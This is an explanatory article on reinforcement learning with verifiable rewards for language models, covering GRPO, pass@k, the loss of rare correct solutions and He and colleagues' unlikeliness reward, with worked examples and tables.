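# Rewarding rare correct solutions in reinforcement learning with verifiers

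## Background: learning from a verifier, and what repeated sampling measures

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the right attempts and lowers that of the wrong ones. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming. It usually makes a single attempt more likely to succeed, but correct solutions that the model used to produce only once in several hundred attempts often become even rarer and can stop appearing. Some researchers have tried to prevent this loss with a *rarity bonus*, which rewards a correct output more the less often the current model produces it.

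Most of the evidence comes from research models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Commercial models are much larger, and the figures below may not hold for them.

### The policy and the verifier

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, therefore treats a model as a conditional distribution π(y | x), the probability of output y given problem x. Researchers in the field call this distribution a *policy*. Sampling from the policy means drawing one output from it, and two samples for the same problem will usually differ. A problem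 may have several correct outputs, and one correct proof may be a thousand times more likely than another.

A *verifier* is an automatic check that returns 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. For a contest problem in ordinary language, it usually compares the final answer with a known one, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number also gets a 1. For code, it runs tests. The check is strictest for formal proofs. The proof assistant Lean, a program with its own language for stating theorems and proofs, checks each proof step by step. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model on about 9,600 theorem statements in Lean, rewarding a proof only if every step was valid. The reward doesn't depend on how often the policy produces an output, so two accepted proofs both score 1 even if the policy writes one in half of its attempts and the other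 in one of every five hundred.

### One training step

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each problem the policy first writes a *group* of G outputs. He and colleagues used G = 32, and groups of 8 or 16 are common. The verifier gives output i a reward rᵢ of 0 or 1. GRPO then turns each reward into an *advantage*, the number that sets how strongly, and in which direction, the update changes the probability of that output:

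Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that G = 8 and one output is correct. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct output gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.38. If seven outputs are correct, each gets about +0.38 and the wrong one gets about −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group gives no learning signal, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) note in *F-GRPO*.

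This wastes a little computing time on easy problems, but on hard ones it also slows learning. When the policy solves a problem once in 512 attempts, about 98% of groups of eight contain no correct output, and none of those groups moves the policy towards a solution. He et al. leave out uniform groups and wait until they have enough mixed ones for an update. This saves computation but doesn't help the policy solve the problems left out.

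The last stage changes the model's parameters. Write ρᵢ for the probability of output i under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. GRPO maximises the group's average of

min( ρᵢ · Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ )

minus a penalty for drift. The clip function holds ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a correct output stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a wrong one stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. This limits how far one batch of samples can move the model.

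The drift penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the *starting model*, the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. To compute the divergence, one samples outputs from the current policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under that policy to its probability under the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. He and colleagues used β = 0.02 by default. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a β of only 0.0001, and its engineers periodically replaced the reference model in the penalty with a recent copy of the policy because the penalty otherwise came to dominate long runs. Other teams drop the penalty.

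### Pass@k and the value of a rare solution

Let p be the probability that one sampled output solves a given problem, summed over all the correct outputs the policy might write. The chance that k independent samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

He and colleagues write N in place of k. A benchmark score is the average of this quantity over the benchmark's problems. Since nobody knows p exactly, evaluators draw n outputs per problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k outputs picked from those n would include a correct one. At k = 1 the measure is ordinary accuracy. At k in the hundreds it measures *coverage*, the share of problems a model can solve given many samples. Coverage is directly useful when a good verifier exists. For example, a user can generate 500 candidate proofs, run Lean on all of them and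 keep one that passes.

Raising pass@1 and raising pass@512 depend on progress on different problems. He and colleagues calculated the effect of a 20% relative rise in p, which clipping makes a natural size for one update. For a problem with p = 1/512, the rise lifts pass@512 from about 63% to about 70%, but pass@1 only goes from 0.20% to 0.23%, a change too small to notice on any benchmark. For a problem with p = 1/2, it lifts pass@1 from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 was already almost exactly 100%. A small proportional rise in p increases pass@k most when p = 1/k, so getting better results from 512 samples requires working on problems that the model now solves about once in 512 attempts.

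Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, drew a harsher conclusion from the same formula, that almost every update on a problem with a correct sample does not meaningfully improve coverage but still narrows the policy. They reason that one success in a group of eight suggests p is near 1/8, and at p = 1/8 pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. But 1/8 is a crude estimate. A group of eight will occasionally contain a success on a problem with p = 1/512, and a rarity bonus is meant to exploit such successes.

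### Sharpening, and the dispute over it

*Sharpening* is training that concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured, without making new ones reachable. The usual sign is that pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays flat or falls. For example, a starting model might solve two test problems with probabilities 0.20 and 0.01, and training might change these to 0.60 and 0. Average pass@1 would rise from 10.5% to 30%, but average pass@256 would fall from about 96% to 50% because the model could no longer solve the second problem.

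*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Trained models scored higher at k = 1, but their starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one of the paper's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Almost all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones its starting model could also solve.

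At large k, a model may hit the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems that the starting model had solved. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 helped the trained model slightly, as did sampling it with more randomness, but the starting model still did better at large k. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, raised the success rate at every k. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would do the same.

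Researchers on the other side argue that these experiments stopped too early. Their main evidence is ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, which reported that long training lets a model reach regions of solution space that the starting model did not. *BroRL* (2025) accepts that result and proposes much larger groups as a second way to scale. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, tried to reconcile the two sides. In their analysis, training first raises the probability of good answers that are already common, while the probability of a better but rare answer stays flat or falls. Once the common answer's probability nears its ceiling, its updates shrink, and occasional samples of the rare answer can start to make that answer more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning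 in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to the measure itself. It proposes a version of pass@k that accounts for whether the reasoning is correct, and argues on that basis that RLVR does promote correct reasoning.

Later tests gave the optimists limited support. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve even with 1,024 samples, and NVIDIA's long-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters also did poorly on them. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found more problems with verified successes only before training than only after it.

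In 2026 the debate moved from whether the curves cross to how often, by how much and why. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) is the most careful statistical work on these questions. Scores at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars cannot establish a crossing. Yang tested nine public models at the usual limits on output length. Only one met a stricter criterion, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for multiple tests. Changing the length limit alone could change the result. On the same 1,000 problems, one trained model showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, 31% of the starting model's outputs were cut off and counted as wrong, compared with 12% of the trained model's.

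With that handicap mostly removed, the curves of two models with 1.5 billion parameters, including ProRL, did cross those of their starting models on 1,060 fresh competition problems. The trained models led by 8 and 11 points at k = 1 and trailed by about 2 at k = 128. For two models with 7 billion parameters, the results did not support a loss. Chen Yang also trained four GRPO variants from one small starting model, and all four fell behind it near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. The losses came from the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model had settled on a single wrong answer. The effect of training can differ greatly between problems. The starting model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts, and after ProRL training the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

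Large gains in coverage remain hard to find. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting models. Most of the improvement in pass@1 came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often on problems the starting model could already sometimes solve. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points on any test set. Eight attempts are too few to measure coverage well, and all the starting models could already write long chains of reasoning, so the result applies mainly to models of that kind. A practitioners' report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes the familiar trade-off in a 14-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of thirty problems, that fall would amount to one problem.

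However, a model can learn to solve new problems even if its total falls. Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems through training and found that some the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number stopped being solvable. When they updated the model only on problems where every attempt in the group failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Their verifier gives wrong outputs −1, and they do not rely on GRPO's group average, so an all-wrong group can still change the policy. Other recipes raise pass@k at both small and large k. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains in pass@1 and pass@32 when reinforcement learning starts before the model has been trained on worked solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains up to pass@256, but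 it uses a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems, so part of that gain comes from outside the model. Sharpening now looks like a common but avoidable result of ordinary recipes on small models.

According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems most at risk are those a model can solve only by repeated sampling. Sampling sometimes produces a correct output for these problems, but GRPO often fails to make that output more likely. He et al. traced part of this failure to a *rank bias*, a tendency to reinforce likely correct outputs more often than unlikely ones, and proposed an *unlikeliness reward* to counter it. Their proposal and its successors aim to raise the probability of rare correct outputs through training.

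## Why ordinary training loses rare correct solutions

Researchers have proposed four explanations. GRPO may reinforce likely outputs more reliably than unlikely ones. A common answer may gain probability faster simply because it is common. Small groups of samples may miss rare answers. The divergence that training minimises may penalise leaving out correct answers only lightly. These explanations overlap, but their proponents disagree on whether the cause is the training objective or the procedure that optimises it.

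### Rank bias in theorem proving

He and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write some Lean proofs. They trained it with GRPO for one pass through their 9,600 theorems, then sampled 512 proofs for each of 200 held-out theorems. GRPO raised pass@k considerably for k from 1 to 16, but the gain shrank as k grew, and at the largest values the trained model did worse than the starting model. The result at k = 512 comes from a single trial, so it has no error estimate. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, repeated the experiment with much the same data, and the starting model caught up at about k = 16. For one theorem they examined closely, their GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times in a row.

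He and colleagues checked which proofs gained probability, using the outputs sampled for the first 800 training theorems. They ranked the outputs in each group by probability under the starting model, with rank 1 for the most likely. The *uplift rate* at rank j is the share of correct outputs at that rank that were more probable after training than before. They counted only whether the probability rose, because the sizes of the changes varied enormously. Likely proofs gained probability more often than unlikely ones, and the least likely correct proofs almost never gained any.

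The same bias appeared in a toy problem without language. A small neural network received ten numbers and chose one of 128 actions. Each action had its own hidden list of ten numbers, and the choice was correct if the dot product of the two lists was at least 1. After 200 steps of GRPO, pass@k, the chance of at least one correct choice in k attempts, had improved for every k up to 32. The researchers also tested the network with thresholds of 4 and 5, which only a few of the previously correct actions met. With these thresholds, pass@32 fell during training, and at a threshold of 5 it dropped nearly to chance. Training had rewarded those few actions exactly as much as the other correct ones, but the network became less likely to choose them.

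The researchers blame the optimiser, the procedure that turns the objective into parameter changes. GRPO's objective depends on the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, so raising one proof's probability from 0.001 to 0.0012 counts as much as raising another's from 0.4 to 0.48. The first change also takes far less probability away from other outputs, so rare proofs should be easier to reinforce. Their argument is by elimination and doesn't identify which part of the optimiser is at fault. One supporting finding is that rare proofs gained more often when the researchers took several passes of gradient steps on each batch. They suggest that the early steps bring the common proofs to the clipping limit, after which only the rare ones still contribute.

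The uplift rate compares the beginning of training with the end. Most of the training came after the first 800 theorems, so a rare proof's own update could have made it more likely and later updates could have reversed that gain. GRPO also doesn't always reduce coverage in this setting. He and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained version of the model beat the starting model at pass@128, by 87.5% to 83.1% on the held-out theorems and by 51.2% to 49.2% on miniF2F, a standard set of formal competition problems. Neither comparison went as far as 512 samples.

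### Common answers grow faster

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective itself. They study a policy that chooses directly among finished answers using a softmax. Each answer i has a score zᵢ, and its probability pᵢ is e^zᵢ divided by the sum of such terms over all answers. Its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes each score at the rate pᵢaᵢ, which gives

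d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the policy samples the more likely one more often and therefore reinforces it more often, so its lead grows. The factor p, the answer's probability under the policy, accounts for this difference in sampling.

Suppose that a problem has a common correct answer with probability 0.40, a rare correct answer with probability 0.05 and a wrong answer with probability 0.55. The average reward is 0.45, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.55 and the wrong one has −0.45. With a step size of 1, the scores change by 0.22, 0.0275 and −0.2475. The common answer rises to about 0.509 and the rare one to about 0.0525, so the ratio between them goes from 8 to 9.7. Repeating the step gives these values:

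| Steps taken | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer | Ratio of common to rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.0500 | 0.550 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.0525 | 0.439 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 0.616 | 0.0520 | 0.332 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.0492 | 0.247 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 0.810 | 0.0421 | 0.148 | 19.2 |

The probability of the rare correct answer rises at first. By the third step it has fallen below its starting value, even though the policy now answers correctly 75% of the time.

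Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few answers is inevitable unless the objective changes. In an experiment on a grid with four equally good regions, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an extra reward for spreading probability out. Their alternative objective, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's frequency.

For equally rewarded answers, though, their equation supports a weaker conclusion, because the advantages of correct answers shrink towards zero as the policy approaches perfect accuracy, so the ratio grows more and more slowly. The factor p also depends on the optimization method. The natural gradient, which measures step size by how much the distribution changes, cancels this factor, so two correct answers keep their ratio while the expected reward still rises. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards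 and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that every policy that is always right has an expected reward of 1, whether it writes one answer or thousands. The objective therefore permits collapse without favouring it, and ordinary gradient ascent is what moves the policy towards collapse.

All of a language model's outputs share the same parameters, so an update on one changes the probability of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) measured this effect in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, using correct solutions that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote to competition problems. Reinforcing one solution tended to raise the probability of others that used the same method. It had little effect on solutions that used a different method, or made them less likely. This could also produce the rank bias that He and colleagues saw. A likely proof usually has similar proofs in its group, and updates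 on those raise its probability too, while an unusual proof may be raised only by its own update.

### Correct answers missing from the group

The equation above averages over every answer the policy might write. A real update uses one group, which may contain no rare correct answer at all. Plyusov and colleagues calculated how often this happens. Let μ be the probability that an output is correct and τ the probability that it belongs to some rare set of correct outputs. The chance that a group contains both correct and wrong outputs, and so changes the policy, but includes nothing from the rare set is

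(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

The first term is the chance of sampling nothing from the rare set. The other two terms remove groups that are entirely correct and groups that are entirely wrong.

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the formula puts the probability that a group changes the policy without sampling the rare set at 0.48 for G = 2, 0.84 for G = 8 and 0.006 for G = 256. It peaks at 0.86 for G = 6. Groups of two often leave the policy unchanged because both outputs get the same reward, and groups of 256 nearly always include a rare correct answer. The usual group sizes are in between, and even at G = 32 the probability is about one half.

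Such an update can reduce the rare answers further. If the group contains the common correct answer and the wrong answer from the table but not the rare correct one, one step of the simplified update rule that Plyusov and colleagues analyse raises the total probability of a correct answer from 0.45 to 0.56 but lowers the rare answer's probability from 0.050 to 0.049. They also simulated a policy over 128,000 answers, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small part of the correct answers. Very small and very large groups preserved more of them.

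They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using five group sizes. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows how much the negative log-likelihood rose for a fixed set of correct solutions that were rare under the starting model. A larger number means these solutions became less likely.

| Group size | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Rise for rare correct solutions |
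|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

Coverage was lowest at G = 8 and partly recovered at larger group sizes, as the formula suggests. With groups of two, the trained model beat its starting model at pass@256. This is one sweep on one model, and it doesn't show that the missed answers caused the differences in coverage, because training with groups of two also changes the policy less often.

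Small groups can introduce another error. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a group's average reward falls below the policy's true success rate in about half of all groups. Every output in those groups gets too high an advantage, so training pushes too hard towards the correct outputs that happened to be sampled.

Chance alone can start the process. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated a policy over 300 possible responses with two correct *modes*, each a set of responses representing one way to solve the problem. In the first experiment, each mode had 20 responses, and the two modes started with equal probabilities. They would have stayed equal with unlimited samples, but with groups of 8, 16 or 32 samples, one mode became more probable than the other. The gap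 was generally larger for smaller groups.

In a second experiment, a mode counted as under-sampled once a group contained, on average, fewer than one response from it. This happened to one of the modes within 1,000 steps in 832 of 900 runs (92.4%). Only 2.6% of those modes rose back above the threshold in the next 200 updates, and the typical one fell quickly towards zero. The runs included a KL penalty, with β set to 0.01 or 0.05.

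The first of these percentages depends on the settings. In the most lopsided runs, the smaller mode had only 5 responses and began with about 19% of the probability, so a group of eight contained about 1.5 of its responses on average, and the mode was already close to being lost. The low rate of recovery is more informative, but each simulated response had its own score, whereas in a language model an update on another problem might revive a lost method.

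Losing a rare answer does not necessarily reduce coverage. Pass@k for a problem depends on the total probability of all its correct answers, so moving probability from a rare proof to a common proof of the same theorem does not lower it. Coverage falls if the model also stops using the rare proof's method on another theorem that no other method can solve. Plyusov and colleagues tested whether coverage can fall even when correct answers do not compete, using mazes that each had only one path counted as correct. Pass@k still fell early in training. By the end, models trained with GRPO solved between 65.6% and 75.8% of the mazes at the first attempt, depending on the group size, and between 67.3% and 76.9% in 256 attempts. The extra attempts hardly helped because the models had become so repetitive. Some of the loss must therefore come from updates on one problem that lower the probability of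 the only correct answer to another.

### What the KL penalty should preserve

In theory the KL penalty protects rare correct answers. GRPO with the penalty approximately maximises

J(π) = expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best choice would be

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward of output y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct output has r = 1, so the formula multiplies all of them by the same number, and any two keep the ratio they had in the starting model. One can also see this from a decomposition in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The divergence splits into a part that depends only on total accuracy and parts that depend on how the correct outputs, and likewise the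 wrong ones, divide their probability among themselves. The reward is the same however the correct outputs divide theirs, so the cheapest division copies the starting model.

In the earlier three-answer example, with β = 0.02, the best policy gives the common answer a probability of 0.889, the rare one 0.111 and the wrong one almost nothing. The rare answer's probability should more than double, whereas unpenalised gradient ascent drove it below 0.05. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its wrong outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. The optimum doesn't lose rare correct answers, so the loss must arise in training, either because sampling and gradient steps don't reach the optimum or because the network can't represent it.

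Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of rare correct solutions to the direction of the KL divergence. Maximising J is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), the *reverse KL*, which averages log(π/π*) over outputs from the policy. Outputs that the policy never produces don't enter this average, so missing a whole region of correct answers may increase the divergence only slightly. The *forward KL*, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over outputs from the ideal distribution and becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them a probability of zero.

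In the example, a policy that always writes the common answer has a reverse KL of log(1/0.889), or about 0.118. Multiplied by β = 0.02, this reduces J by 0.0024, as much as losing 0.24 percentage points of accuracy would. A policy that keeps the rare answer but loses slightly more accuracy than that would score lower. Dymetman gives a similar example with three correct answers whose ideal shares are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. When β is small enough, a policy with nearly those shares and 93% accuracy scores lower than one with 98% accuracy that gives 0.88 to a single answer. This matters when the network can't represent the ideal distribution and can only approximate it. The choice between approximations depends increasingly on accuracy alone as β gets smaller.

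The penalty also does little to bring back a lost answer. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the gradients of both divergences for a softmax policy. The forward KL changes an answer's score by its target probability minus its current one. The reverse KL's change is multiplied by the answer's current probability, as in Sinha and colleagues' equation. Suppose the rare answer's probability has fallen to 0.001, its target is 0.111, and the common answer has the rest. The forward KL raises the rare answer's score by 0.110, while the reverse KL raises it by only about 0.005, before β shrinks that further.

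The experimental support for this explanation is mixed. The standard GRPO run of Kruszewski and colleagues had no KL penalty, so its loss of coverage isn't evidence of what the penalty does. When they set β to 0.1, the model kept its coverage, and only three of the 200 test theorems went from solvable to unsolved. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues raised β from 0.02 to 0.1 and also stopped the decline at large k, but the trained model did not do much better there than the starting model, and rare proofs still seldom gained probability. A strong reverse-KL penalty preserved coverage in both experiments without extending it much. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the reverse KL with protecting what a model already knows. He argues that supervised training, which minimises a forward KL, moves probability away from old abilities to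 cover new examples, while reinforcement learning leaves those abilities largely intact. His argument compares two ways of teaching a model something new, so it can hold even if correct answers to the same problem displace one another.

### The objective or the procedure

Sinha et al. blame the training objective for the loss of rare correct solutions, while He et al. and Li et al. say the objective doesn't favor any correct answer over another. For single outputs, the second view is correct. Expected reward depends only on the total probability of correct answers, not on how it is divided among them. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the ratios between their probabilities in the reference model.

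The objective can favor one whole method of solving a problem over another. Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed KL penalty prevents concentration on one method if its average reward is far enough above the next one's. Suppose the common method succeeds in 90% of attempts and the rare one in 60%, and training can shift probability between them but can't make either more reliable. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the common method's probability to the rare one's by e^(0.3/0.02), or more than three million. The guarantee about ratios assumes that the model can keep the rare method's successes and discard its failures. Real models can do this only in part, so training can lose less reliable methods even if it reaches the best policy available.

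The same researchers prove, under idealised assumptions, that GRPO and two of its variants tend to put almost all probability on one method. In their experiments, accuracy fell suddenly late in training with five recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty. These falls are only indirect evidence about the loss of rare answers, because they are a more severe failure than sharpening, in which pass@1 keeps rising.

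The two explanations also differ on what happens to a rare answer. Under rank bias, a proof loses probability even though the policy sampled it and the verifier accepted it. If this is the main problem, a larger reward for such proofs should help. The missed-sample analysis concerns answers that never appeared in the group. One could separate the two effects by measuring a rare proof's probability just after its own update and again at the end of training.

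A bonus can act only on outputs that the policy has sampled. A proof with probability 1/512 appears in about 6% of groups of 32 samples. He and colleagues trained on each theorem once, with one group per theorem, so about 94% of such proofs would never be sampled, and no bonus could reinforce them directly. They could benefit only if the effect of rewarding unusual proofs of other theorems carried over. Li and colleagues make this objection to every method that rewards diversity only among the policy's current samples. They propose replay instead, which stores correct outputs from the starting model and trains on them again when they become less likely. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare proof, but the compute they require grows in proportion to the group size G. A bonus is therefore most useful while the policy still occasionally produces the rare answer.

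## Ranking correct outputs by likelihood: the unlikeliness reward

He and colleagues proposed two changes to GRPO to counter the rank bias. The *unlikeliness reward* gives a correct proof less reward if the policy was already likely to write it. The second change is to take several gradient steps on each batch of samples instead of one. They tested the changes separately and together on the same Lean prover, which solved the most theorems during training when both were used.

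### The formula

The trainer computes the probability of every output in a group under the policy that produced it. GRPO needs this number anyway for the ratio ρ, so the method adds almost no computation. The trainer then sorts the whole group, including the wrong outputs, from most to least likely, and gives output i the reward

rᵢ = Rᵢ · (1 − β_rank · (G − rankᵢ) / G)

Here Rᵢ is the verifier's reward, 1 or 0, so a wrong output still gets 0 whatever its rank. The coefficient β_rank sets how strongly rank affects the reward and is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. He and colleagues fixed β_rank at 0.25.

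Their paper defines the ranks inconsistently: it gives their range as 1 to G but assigns rank 0 to the most likely output. The figures in this section use ranks that start at 0, so a correct output gets 0.75 if it is the most likely in its group and almost 1 if it is the least likely. Starting at 1 would raise every correct output's reward by 0.25/G, which is less than 0.01 for groups of 32.

No reward exceeds 1, so the formula is really a discount on likely proofs. It works as a bonus for rare ones because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Take a group of eight in which the verifier accepts the outputs at ranks 0, 3 and 7. The mean reward is about 0.320 and the standard deviation about 0.417, which gives these advantages:

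| Output | Reward with the bonus | Advantage without the bonus | Advantage with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, rank 0 (most likely) | 0.750 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Correct, rank 3 | 0.844 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Correct, rank 7 (least likely) | 0.969 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Each of the five wrong outputs | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The rarest proof's reward is 1.29 times the most likely proof's, but its advantage is 1.51 times as large because GRPO subtracts the same mean from both. GRPO lowers the probability of the wrong outputs about as strongly as it would without the bonus. The bonus mostly shifts reinforcement from the likely proof to the unlikely one.

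Using ranks instead of probabilities keeps the rewards within a narrow range. The probabilities of complete proofs can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a bonus proportional to 1/probability could let a single proof dominate the update. But ranks ignore the size of the differences. A group of 32 nearly identical proofs still has a most likely and a least likely member, and their rewards differ by almost a quarter. A long proof also tends to rank as rarer than a short one, even if its method is ordinary, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

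### Which theorems the bonus affects

The effect of the bonus depends heavily on how many outputs in the group are correct. The next table shows the formula's results for groups of 32 outputs, the size He and colleagues used. These calculations are not in their paper.

| Correct outputs in the group | Advantage of each without the bonus | Most likely correct output, with the bonus | Least likely correct output, with the bonus |
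|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at any rank | 5.57 | 5.57 | 5.57 |
| 2, at ranks 0 and 31 | 3.87 | 3.27 | 4.40 |
| 16, at every second rank from 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| 31, with the wrong output at rank 31 | 0.18 | −0.54 | 0.87 |

When only one output in a group is correct, the bonus has no effect. Discounting that output's reward shrinks the group's standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount. The output's advantage is √(G − 1) regardless of its rank.

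Pass@512 depends most on theorems that the policy proves about once in 512 attempts. When a group of 32 attempts at such a theorem contains a correct proof, it contains exactly one 97% of the time. The bonus acts on groups with several correct proofs, so it almost never changes an update on these theorems. Its effect relative to plain GRPO is largest where nearly every attempt already succeeds.

Any benefit for the hardest theorems must come mainly from transfer. The policy might keep an unusual method because the bonus rewarded it on an easy theorem, then use it on a hard one where the common methods fail. The toy problem with 128 actions tests something close to this, because the network trained on an easy threshold and was tested on stricter ones. Pass@32 at the strictest threshold, which had collapsed under plain GRPO, rose considerably with the unlikeliness reward, and the network spread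 its choices over more actions. Rewarding rare choices during training had kept the few useful actions available. However, every action that passes the strict test in the toy problem also passes the easy one, whereas the unusual proofs of easy theorems may not include the methods that hard theorems need.

### When a correct proof loses probability

He et al. write that the verifier still determines the direction of every update, so correct outputs gain probability and wrong ones lose it. This depends on their trainer dropping groups whose outputs are all correct or all wrong before it applies the unlikeliness reward. Otherwise, in a group of 32 correct proofs, the discounted rewards would average about 0.87, and the 16 likeliest proofs would get negative advantages just for being likely.

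But the rule doesn't cover a group that is almost entirely correct. Suppose that 31 of 32 outputs are correct and the wrong one is the least likely. The mean reward is about 0.84, but the most likely correct proof gets only 0.75. Its advantage is about −0.54, so the update makes it less likely. The same happens to each of the 12 most likely correct proofs, which would have had an advantage of +0.18 without the bonus. The claim is therefore false for some groups. The paper doesn't include this calculation either.

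The reversal can't happen when at most three quarters of the group's outputs are correct, because the mean reward is then below 0.75, the smallest reward a correct output can get. If the wrong outputs are spread evenly through the ranking, the reversal begins when 28 of 32 outputs are correct. He et al. don't report how many of their groups reached that level.

The reversal probably doesn't hurt coverage. A theorem that the policy proves in 31 of 32 attempts will still have a pass@512 of practically 1 if its success rate falls slightly. Any harm should appear at N = 1 or 2, where the experiments did show a small decline. The reversal may also be self-limiting, because a proof that loses enough probability drops in the ranking and another proof then receives the largest discount.

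Some later evidence suggests that reinforcing likely correct outputs can do harm. *GRPODropout* (2026) describes a method that removes some high-probability correct outputs from each update and recentres the remaining advantages. The method performed better than plain GRPO in experiments with three model sizes and ten benchmarks, although it did not beat the strongest competing method at every size. Removing an output only stops the update from reinforcing it directly, whereas a negative advantage lowers its probability, so the experiments are better evidence for reducing the reward for likely proofs than for penalising them.

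### More gradient steps per batch

The second remedy does not change the reward. Standard implementations of GRPO take one gradient step on each batch of outputs and then discard it. He and colleagues instead made two or three passes over each batch. They call these passes *PPO epochs*, after Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping rule.

With a single step, clipping has no effect because the trainer computes the gradient while the policy is still identical to the one that produced the samples, so every ratio ρ equals 1. From the second step on, the ratios differ. Suppose the first step raises a common proof's probability by 25% and a rare proof's by 3%. With a clipping limit of 20%, the common proof stops contributing to the gradient, while the rare proof's probability continues to rise. He and colleagues suggest that extra steps help rare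 proofs in this way.

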